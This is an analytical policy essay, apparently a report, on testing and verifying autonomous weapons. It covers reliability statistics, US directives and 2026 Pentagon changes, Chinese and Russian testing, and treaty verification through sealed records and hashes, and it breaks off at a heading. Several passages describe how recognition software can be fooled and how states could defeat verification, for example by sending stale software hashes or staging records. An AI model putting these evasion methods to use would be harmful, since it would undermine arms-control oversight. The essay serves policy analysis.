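Suppose a navy wants a loitering munition that a frigate can launch over a disputed strait. The munition circles over a set area of sea for up to an hour, uses a camera to search for missile boats, and dives into one without human approval. It can fail by missing a missile boat or by attacking something else, such as a ferry. Testers should count these errors separately, because a munition that attacked every vessel in the area would never miss a missile boat.

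Engineers first turn what the navy wants into measurable requirements. The munition might have to recognise nine missile boats out of ten at three kilometres, attack no more than one other vessel for every thousand it examines, and never leave its assigned area. Writing these down exposes contradictions, such as between a long search and a small battery, but not requirements that nobody thought of. If nobody asks how a group of munitions should behave when several boats leave port together, the group may sink them all within a minute and still pass every test.

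The recognition software learns from labelled pictures of ships, so engineers check the pictures for wrong labels and for gaps, such as a shortage of ferries at dusk. They also keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. If photographs of one boat from the same afternoon end up in both sets, a high score may show only that the software has memorised that boat. These checks cannot supply pictures of things nobody has photographed, such as camouflage nets and paint that a rival may keep hidden until a war starts.

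In simulation, engineers can run the software through a million patrols over a virtual sea and repeat any that went wrong. This is the cheapest way to find rare combinations, such as a ferry crossing in front of a missile boat in the rain. But the simulation includes only the glare, spray and dirt that programmers added to the virtual camera's view. If the real lens can fog up and they didn't model that, the problem won't appear even in a million simulated patrols. Engineers therefore compare some simulated patrols with real ones and trust the simulation only as far as the two agree.

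Range trials use the real munition, usually with a dummy warhead, against towed or remotely controlled hulls. They reveal problems the simulation left out, such as engine vibration that blurs the picture or salt that corrodes a connector. Few trials are held because each one costs money and needs suitable weather. Range officers keep ferries and fishing boats away for safety, so the trials don't test how the munition responds to the vessels it is most likely to attack by mistake.

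In operational tests, ordinary sailors launch the munition, and another team plays the enemy and tries to fool it. Paul Scharre describes one such contest in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. These tricks worked because the robot had learned to recognise people walking. A test like this can find faults that engineers would never look for, but only if the opposing team happens to try the right trick. A navy may also keep its best jamming methods out of the test in case a foreign spy ship is recording.

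The test results help the navy decide when and where officers may use the weapon. If the munition confused ferries with missile boats at night, the navy could restrict it to daylight or to water with no ferry route. Such limits keep the weapon in conditions like those of its trials, so the results are more likely to hold in war. The limits fail when commanders ignore them or when the battle differs from the plan. In 2003, Patriot batteries that the US Army had set up for heavy missile attacks shot down friendly aircraft. The batteries were operating amid thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

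Once the munition is in service, the navy can monitor what its camera records and how its software responds. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than errors. If the munition attacks anything that scores above 0.90 as a missile boat, a ferry that scores 0.88 alerts the navy to the problem before anyone is killed. But when the munition explodes, it destroys any records it has not already sent by radio, and jamming may prevent it from sending them.

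Each software change requires more testing. Recognition software is usually a neural network, which stores what it has learned in millions of shared numerical settings, so an update that trains it to recognise a new missile boat may also change how it classifies a ferry. Engineers can rerun earlier simulated patrols overnight to check whether old faults have returned, but they also need new patrols, because after many rounds they may have tuned the software to pass the old ones. Live trials cannot be repeated overnight, so a navy that updates its software every month will mostly deploy versions that have never been through one.

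### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Suppose each trial is independent of the others and the weapon succeeds with probability R. The chance that it succeeds in all n trials is Rⁿ. Testers who want to show a reliability of R at 95 percent confidence need enough trials that a weapon no better than R would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect run. For any level of confidence C, they solve Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives

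n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon is at least 99 percent reliable, testers need 299 trials without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). If one trial fails, they need 473 trials in total.

| Reliability to be shown, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
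| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99 percent | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Whether an army can afford 299 test shots depends on the price of the weapon. The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so 299 shots would cost about $1.2 billion. With $2,000 attack drones, they would cost about $600,000. Cheap drones could therefore become the most thoroughly tested autonomous weapons, if their owners were willing to take the time.

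A weapon that fails once in a thousand times would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. This does not mean that a weapon with a perfect run has a 95 percent chance of meeting the standard. If a navy tested 20 designs that all failed slightly too often, it could expect roughly one of them to pass by luck. A design that meets the standard can also fail the test. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a weapon must fail no more than about once in 28,000 times.

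Even a weapon that meets the standard will fail repeatedly if armed forces use it heavily. At one failure in 1,000 engagements, 10,000 engagements produce ten failures on average, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. Most failures might be harmless duds. But if all ten were attacks on a rival's vessels, and each had a one-in-eight chance (an invented figure) of leading to sustained fighting, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74 percent.

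Makers of self-driving cars face the same statistical problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12 years to cover that distance. A navy has the added difficulty that it cannot test its weapons in wartime encounters during peacetime, while car companies can test on the streets where their customers will drive.

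Engineers can use other evidence of reliability besides counts of trials. Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests could not show this, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so regulators rely on parts whose behaviour engineers understand, independent backups and long service records. The munition's designers could borrow some of these methods. A simple separate circuit could prevent the warhead from arming outside the box, whatever the recognition software did, and engineers could test that circuit very thoroughly. They can't reason about the recognition software in the same way, because nobody can list all the images that would lead it to mistake a ferry for a missile boat.

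### Why errors in war may be more common than tests suggest

The formula measures reliability only in the conditions of the trials. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on military AI, uses a separate term, robustness, for performance that also holds up outside the conditions the designers intended. Suppose the munition fails once in 1,000 engagements in clear air but three times in 100 in fog. If a fifth of its wartime engagements take place in fog, its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.0068, almost seven times the rate the navy would find by testing only on clear days. The navy could test every combination of conditions separately, but day or night, calm or rough sea, and clear or foggy air already make eight combinations, and showing 99.9 percent reliability in each would take almost 24,000 trials in total without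 a failure.

Trials are also usually not independent. Thirty launches on one afternoon share the same light, sea and perhaps batch of batteries, so testers learn little from the last launch that they did not learn from the first. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from zero (unrelated) to one (identical). With 30 launches a day and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so 2,995 launches count as only about 440 independent launches. If every launch succeeded, the test would then show about 99.3 percent reliability instead of 99.9 percent.

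Shared software causes failures to cluster in war. Suppose a navy sends out 100 munitions together, and each attacks the wrong vessel on one patrol in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, a mistaken attack occurs on about one joint patrol in ten, and ten at once will practically never happen. But if all the errors come from a single fault, such as misreading low sun on wet decks, all 100 munitions attack the wrong vessels on one joint patrol in 1,000, and none do on the rest. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a reliability figure does not show the difference, although a rival is far more likely to interpret 100 simultaneous attacks as deliberate than a single one.

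Random trials can also miss weaknesses that an enemy would deliberately look for. If one paint pattern in 100,000 makes the software classify a ferry as a missile boat, random trials will probably never include it. An enemy that discovers the pattern by experimenting on a captured munition can use it every time. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that image-recognition software classified as a rifle from almost every angle.

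Armed forces would mostly use such tricks to hide, but a government might also want its rival's weapon to hit the wrong target. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded American weapons to trigger an incident, since the United States could then lose its bases in a country or its right to fly over it. Testers cannot estimate that risk from error rates in ordinary trials, because it depends on what an enemy knows and wants.

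Rivals will not share their patrol software, so testers who want to know how two sides' weapons would react to each other have to build a substitute for the other side's software from intelligence reports and guesswork. Even a good substitute goes out of date quickly, because if each side updates its software once a month, a new, untested combination appears about every two weeks.

### American rules and test offices

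The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires most of the test stages that the munition went through. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", attack its computers and look for behaviour its designers did not expect. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from an operator.

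After a software change, testers must check that important safety features still work and identify any new "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. If an update changed how a weapon moves between states, for instance by letting it go from searching to attacking without rechecking the target, the Pentagon's test office could require a new operational test of the whole system.

The directive's definition of failure is usefully broad. It includes failures caused by human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a munition that dives into a decoy has failed even if every part worked as designed. The definition of an unintended engagement is less helpful for preventing escalation, because it covers only attacks on targets that commanders did not intend. If a munition sinks a missile boat as ordered, the test record would count that as a success even if the rival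 government mistook the attack for the start of an invasion.

The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability or testing. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and its makers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether "sufficient confidence" requires 30 trials or 3,000. The earlier version required the tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and Scharre (2023) considers the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will work as expected. Officials should adjust the standard to the possible consequences of a mistake, so a patrol boat near a Chinese submarine base should have to pass a harder test than a drone over an empty desert.

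The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from review by senior officials, though not from testing. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and another covers those that defend uncrewed vessels. An armed drone boat that automatically shot at attacking drones could therefore avoid the senior review, even though two such boats might start an exchange of fire that neither navy had foreseen. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

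Nobody outside the government knows how strictly officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on particular weapons, according to *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still largely silent in June 2026. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or some had passed one in secret.

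President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The order also called for standard TEVV methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one. But it also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without specifying which barriers are unnecessary. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough to study how the changes might endanger American troops.

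There was no news of the new version's release by the end of November, so it is too early to know whether it will strengthen or weaken the testing rules. The removal of "reliable" and "predictable" from the Geneva text does not prove that the United States will drop such standards from its own policy.

Fewer people are now available to enforce the rules. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check the armed services' tests independently. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides how much retesting a software change requires. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He argued that much of its work duplicated that of others. Even if he was right, the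 remaining staff now have more autonomous weapons to examine, and the services have less reason to fear an outside check.

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Its strategy treats slow testing and certification as obstacles and accepts a greater risk of flawed systems in return for speed. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had found risks in using their systems in operations, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows that risks were being looked for. But three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their projects'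 requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

Hegseth's newer programmes move testing closer to the units that will use the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, aims to have it operating by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. Soldiers and sailors will find practical faults quickly this way. But competition organisers naturally count hits on the right targets, and they will learn little about mistaken attacks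 unless they include civilian vessels such as ferries and deduct points for hitting them.

Testers may also lack independence from the people who deploy the weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force would handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. This would not be entirely new, since the services already run many of their own tests. But a commander with a deadline for fielding drones may be tempted to accept inadequate testing, which makes an independent check more valuable.

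A September 2026 Pentagon memo on defences against drones requires commanders to consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and lets officials grant temporary approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. There is good reason for haste, since troops without such defences may die while they wait for approval. But the memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and nobody can be sure whether a software update has done so without testing it.

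The Pentagon has been more cautious about code written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules in force since 8 September, a person must review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software. Such review helps much less with a neural network than with ordinary code, because a programmer can read code but can't tell from a network's numerical settings which ships it will confuse.

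These rules may soon have to govern weapons with greater autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance to say that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. Officials told Bloomberg that people still make every critical decision. If that changes, there will be no operator to catch the errors that tests missed.

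### What is known of Chinese and Russian testing

China publishes principles but few details of its tests. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024. He found that Chinese defence experts had many of the same worries about military AI as their American counterparts, including poor data and inadequate testing. The articles don't show whether the Chinese military delays weapons because of these problems.

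The PLA has places where it could test autonomous weapons. In 2018 a group that included the local government began building a test area of about 770 square kilometres for uncrewed boats in the sea near Zhuhai, in southern China. At Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, army units train against a dedicated force that plays a foreign enemy, and similar contests could reveal whether a drone is easy to fool. But Chinese military newspapers have long complained of exercises staged for show. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have little combat data to check their simulations against.

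Russia has more combat data than China or the United States and often tests its weapons in battle. Russian officials said their forces had tried out more than 300 types of weapon in Syria. One was the Uran-9, a small remotely controlled tank. In 2018 Russian military researchers reported that its operators had lost contact with it 17 times for about a minute and twice for as long as an hour and a half. Its radio range among buildings was only a few hundred metres. A vehicle that could keep fighting without its operators when contact was lost would need much more testing.

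The war in Ukraine gives Russian engineers new results every day under real jamming and against an enemy that adapts within weeks, conditions that no test range can offer. These results may help engineers hit more targets, but combat is a poor way to measure how often weapons hit the wrong ones. A drone that has lost its radio link sends back no picture of what it hit, and an army at war has little reason to investigate whether the target was a truck or an ambulance.

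China, Russia and the United States do not publish how often their autonomous weapons choose wrong targets. The United States reveals more about its rules than the other two, and its test office publishes an annual report on major programmes.

### Exchanging test methods with rivals

Washington and Beijing plan to exchange practices for testing AI models, but exchanging methods for testing weapons would be harder. Sharing weapons-testing methods would reduce accidents. A common method would also make it easier to interpret a claim such as "99.9 percent reliable", which might be measured per attack, per patrol or per vessel examined. If one navy understood how the other tested its drones, it could better judge whether an incident was a malfunction.

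Americans had a similar debate about sharing nuclear safety devices. John McNaughton, an American official, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech in 1962, and some in Washington hoped that the Soviet Union would build its own. Supporters argued that an unauthorised launch anywhere would endanger everyone. Opponents worried that a foreign government might learn how to defeat the American locks, or might feel safe enough to spread its weapons among more units.

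The recipient may be suspicious too. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and considered giving it locks for them. According to a 2007 report in The New York Times, the Bush administration decided that American law did not allow this. Pakistani officials also feared that the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. China or Russia would have the same reason to refuse American test software. A written method would be much easier for them to accept because their own engineers could program it.

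Test methods also carry a risk that locks do not, because they can make a weapon more effective. A trial may show both why the munition attacks ferries and why it misses missile boats, and engineers who fix the recognition software may correct both faults.

The risk depends on what the rivals exchange. Statistical methods, such as the formula for how many trials are needed, are already in textbooks, so sharing them reveals almost nothing. It would be more useful to share lists of civilian hazards. Two navies could exchange pictures and radar signatures of the ferries, fishing boats and airliners in the South China Sea and agree that their weapons must recognise them. This would do little to help either navy find the other's warships. A few entries could still reveal a weakness. If one navy asked for unusually many trials with low sun, for example, the other might infer that its sensors work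 poorly in that light. Each navy might therefore contribute only hazards that any competent engineer would expect.

Test results are much more sensitive. A navy that learned its rival's munitions failed in fog would attack in fog. Governments also couldn't safely share the methods testers use to fool a weapon, because the other side could use them in battle. They could share a summary, such as whether a weapon passed an agreed test, but a rival would have little reason to believe it without seeing the evidence.

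Rivals could also tell each other how their uncrewed patrol craft behave in peacetime, including how they turn to avoid a collision, how close they come to other ships, and what they do when they lose contact with their operators. Each navy could then simulate thousands of encounters with a simple model of the other's craft, which would partly make up for not having the real software. Sharing this information would reveal something about how to harass the craft, but a navy can learn much of that by watching them at sea. The rules for opening fire would probably have to remain secret, so the simulations could help prevent collisions and misunderstood manoeuvres but would show little about what happens after the first shot.

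## Whether limits on autonomy could be verified

Inspectors have usually checked compliance with missile treaties by counting and measuring objects. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, since the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one. Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. A software update can make a piloted drone autonomous without changing its body or its warhead.

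Inspectors could ask to read the software, but *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that a state could install another version as soon as they left. Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, said verification should reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond (Mittelsteadt, 2021, *AI Verification*). That standard is harder to meet for autonomous boats than for missiles, because a navy could switch a hundred boats to autonomous mode overnight, while building a hundred secret missiles takes years and gives satellites many chances to spot them.

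Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that effective autonomous weapons require extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. That argument is weaker now, because an army can do much of the testing in simulation, or in permitted trials where a person nominally approves each shot.

### Limits on visible features

States could limit the number, size, range or armament of uncrewed weapons and ignore their software. Some Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, not just the nuclear-armed ones. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, piloted or not. Inspectors would look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. A party could cheat by hiding drones in warehouses or keeping civilian ones ready for conversion. Inspectors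 would learn where a party bases its drones and how many it has, but little about how they work.

Inspectors could check a random sample of drones instead of every one. If 100 drones in a fleet of 10,000 carried a forbidden warhead, a sample of about 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling helps much less with software, because the owner could install permitted software on every drone on the day of the visit.

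Limits on visible features also rule out weapons that nobody objects to. Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but that it is too late for one because about 40 countries have armed drones. Large uncrewed warships are a better candidate for limits because they need shipyards and harbours that satellites can watch. A cap of 50 per navy would limit the damage from a fault in their shared software, but it would not show whether a person or software picks their targets.

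### Software, chips and demonstrations

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors examine only the part of a drone that releases its weapons and trace where a firing command can come from. If the command can come only from a human operator's console, software elsewhere in the drone cannot fire the weapons, so the owner could keep the navigation and sensors secret. A party could cheat by hiding a second channel or changing the software later. Even this limited access might show a rival how to hack the firing command. Engineers would have to redesign many existing drones because their parts are too interconnected to inspect separately.

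Inspectors could also look for specialised chips that run AI quickly. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously, but Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Finding the chip proves little, because a piloted drone may use it to follow a target its operator has chosen.

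To detect later changes, inspectors could use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file would produce a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. After examining a drone's firing software, inspectors would keep only its hash, and the drone could later send them the hash of the software it was running. A match would prove that the software had not changed, though not that the inspectors had understood it. A navy that updated its software every month would need monthly inspections. Lamberth and Scharre add that an innocent update on the eve of a war could look like a violation.

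A cheating owner could also program the drone to send the old hash while running new software. To prevent this, some of the hardware would have to be outside the owner's control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe processors that check what an AI chip is doing. Two blocs that distrust each other could each build one for the same device, which would lock if their results differed. A navy would hesitate, however, to put an enemy's processor in its boats. Aarne and Petrie call the use of such processors in weapons speculative, and ask how anyone could stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war began.

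Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres that use thousands of AI chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they say they think states could eventually verify rules on what those chips do, although engineers have yet to build many of the tools. Their methods would help less with drones, because a drone may need only one chip to run the AI that recognises a ship.

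A government could also demonstrate its weapon to foreign officers, who might watch an uncrewed boat approach a target ship, lose its radio link and hold its fire. They would learn something about its sensors and manoeuvres but see none of its code. The demonstration would prove that the boat can wait for approval, but not that it always will. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions only then. Cheating in this way would be harder if the visitors chose the boat and the conditions.

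In a useful demonstration in 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later the governments agreed on how to verify a limit on the size of such tests. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile that Washington said violated the INF Treaty. Russia claimed that its range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. American officials did not attend because a missile's range cannot be determined from a stationary display.

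### Records and wreckage

Altmann accepts that inspectors can hardly ever confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself. He would check afterwards whether a person ordered each attack, using a scheme that he and Mark Gubrud first outlined in 2013:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the command to attack. The weapon records when it fired.
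2. A sealed device with a publicly known design stores a hash of each record and the time.
3. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the owner keeps the records.
4. Months later, the organisation asks for some of the records and calculates their hashes again. It may choose attacks at random or because it suspects a violation.

If the owner had altered a record, the hashes would not match. The hashes reveal nothing by themselves, but the records would show the organisation what the weapon's sensors can see. Altmann expects the cost to be small because armies already record their remote attacks. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by ICRAC, the group of scientists that published the 2013 scheme, argues that the prospect of such a check should be enough to deter cheating.

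A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the device sealed it. The record could still be false, because a party could stage the video or have a program send the command from the operator's console. *A-Tag* (2026), a paper on digital signatures, explains that a valid signature cannot establish that a human was present, and proposes adding a live check. This check would still not show whether the person had thought about the target. A party could also keep unregistered weapons without sealed devices.

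Investigators could also examine weapons that crash or fail to explode. Kallenborn writes that if a drone seems unable to receive commands, it probably acted on its own. Reactions faster than a person's, or hundreds of drones adapting together to events, would also suggest autonomy. A country that wanted to cheat could fit a radio that the software ignores, add a short delay before each shot, or make its drones destroy themselves. The weapon's owner could not choose which secrets to reveal, because its enemy would often have the wreck. The enemy might also tamper with the evidence, so a neutral laboratory would need to collect it quickly.

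### A rule that a person must approve each attack on a crewed ship

Suppose two navies agree that a person must approve every attack on a crewed ship. If software is used to classify ships as crewed or uncrewed, it may misclassify a crewed ship and skip the approval. The navies could avoid this by requiring approval to attack any vessel longer than, say, 15 metres.

Later, one navy's uncrewed boat sinks the other's frigate. According to its records, an officer first saw the frigate on his screen at 14:03:05 and approved the attack at 14:03:17, and the boat fired at 14:03:20.

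| When | Evidence | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Inspection of the boat's firing software, and the stored hash | On that day, the boat could fire only on a command from its console | That a person would be at the console, or that the software would stay the same |
| During the attack | The frigate's radar and radio receivers | When the boat fired, and perhaps that it was in contact with its base | What the radio messages contained |
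| After the attack | Sealed records from the console and the boat | That the console sent an approval three seconds before the shot, after the frigate had been on screen for 12 seconds | That the officer understood the image or felt free to refuse |

The records could also expose careless approvals. An officer who approved 40 attacks in a minute would have spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each. But the scheme might make an attack that an officer had approved look suspicious. To prove that the boat and its console were in contact, the console sends the boat a code right after the attack. If the frigate's escorts jammed the link at that moment, the code would be missing.

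The frigate's government would have to decide within hours whether to retaliate, but Altmann expects the organisation to wait months for the records. His scheme would therefore deter cheating but do little to calm this crisis. The navies could agree to open the record of any sinking within hours, though this would reveal what the boat's sensors had detected. If nobody had approved the attack, the record would prove that the boat's owner had broken the rule, but it would also suggest that the owner had not meant to sink the frigate. A government facing retaliation might therefore be willing to prove its own violation. Requiring the owner to pay compensation without proof of fault would discourage governments from staging such accidents.

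### Two treaties without inspectors

Many arms agreements have no verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, relies on members to share information voluntarily, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia, China and the United States can each veto an investigation.

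The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

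The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but there is no public evidence that any army has used such lasers on a large scale. One reason is that the ban demands less, since it forbids armies to use or transfer the lasers but not to build or store them. A secret stockpile would not violate it. Armies also had little to gain from blinding soldiers permanently when they could shoot them or dazzle them with lasers that remained legal. And doctors could recognise the eye injuries, whereas germ production is easy to hide in civilian industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

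Autonomous weapons resemble germ weapons in that armies expect a great deal from them and much of the work on them can pass for civilian research. An autonomous attack may also look the same as a piloted one. A ban on use alone, like the one China proposed in 2018, would be easier to keep than a ban on development, but it would leave stockpiles in place.

Inspections make compliance more likely but don't guarantee it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems did. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. The inspectors documented the violation, and other members suspended some of Syria's rights.

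### Cheating, refusing inspection and walking out

Russia's record gives the United States reason to insist on inspections, though Russia seems to have largely kept to one treaty without them. It seems to have broken the INF Treaty after inspections under that treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused it in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and NATO later agreed. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused them during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023. But it promised to respect the limits, and American officials thought it had not exceeded them by much.

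China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear weapons. It argues that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. A small force does depend more on secrecy, because a rival that knew where every missile was might be able to destroy them all. But China has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might accept sealed attack records more readily than visits to drone bases, because the records' hashes would not reveal where its forces are.

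Russia and China complain that the United States abandons agreements. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Washington blamed Russian violations for the last two withdrawals, and the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties all allowed members to leave after giving notice. Russia has left agreements too, including a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023. Inspections can expose secret cheating but cannot stop a government from leaving. Better verification would therefore address American worries about Russia more than Russian and Chinese worries about the United States.

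How much proof is enough is partly a political question. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The final treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Daley expects disputes over monitoring AI to keep repeating. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement will use those doubts to demand more access. Better monitoring software could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data. Daley was writing about limits on training AI models, but inspectors of autonomous weapons would face the same problem.

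### Rules that reward cheating and rules that do not

No outside authority forces states to keep arms agreements, so states generally rely on the threat of responding in kind, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

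A simple model shows when the threat of losing an agreement would deter cheating. Suppose a government gains *g* for each week it cheats in secret, its rival has a chance *p* of catching it in any week, and it would lose *L* if the agreement ended. It can cheat for 1/*p* weeks on average, so it gains overall if *g*/*p* is greater than *L*, or *g* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is 100 and *p* is 5 percent, the government gains from cheating when *g* is more than 5. If attack records raised *p* to 20 percent, *g* would have to be more than 20.

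Some rules are worth keeping even if nobody can check, because a government would gain nothing, or would lose, by secretly breaking them. For example, a government that requires a human decision to launch nuclear weapons protects itself against its own software's mistakes, whatever its rival does. A limit on the number of armed drones is different, because a side that secretly exceeds it may win a battle.

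The rule on crewed ships could change from one kind to the other. In peacetime, each navy gains by keeping it, because an unapproved sinking could start a war that its government does not want. Once a war begins and jamming cuts the radio links, a boat that waits for approval may be destroyed before it can fire, so *g* rises sharply. Patell and Guest describe a related problem, that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it could gain by breaking its promise. Years of honest records would then reveal little about how it would behave at the start of a war.

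Rivals could limit the rule to peacetime and to crises short of war, when both have an interest in keeping it. Because software is easy to change, the victim of a violation could also switch its own boats to autonomous mode within hours. But it could do so safely only if it had already developed and tested that mode, so both navies would probably keep the capability ready despite promising not to use it.

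## What talks with Russia and China have produced

Any limit on autonomous weapons, verifiable or not, requires rival governments to agree on its wording. The United States, China and Russia have done this more often than their public disputes suggest. In 2026 all three accepted a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and since 2024 the United States and China have twice announced that people should stay in charge of important military decisions. But the governments mostly agreed to things they were already doing, or chose wording that each could interpret in its own way.

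### The text that states agreed in Geneva

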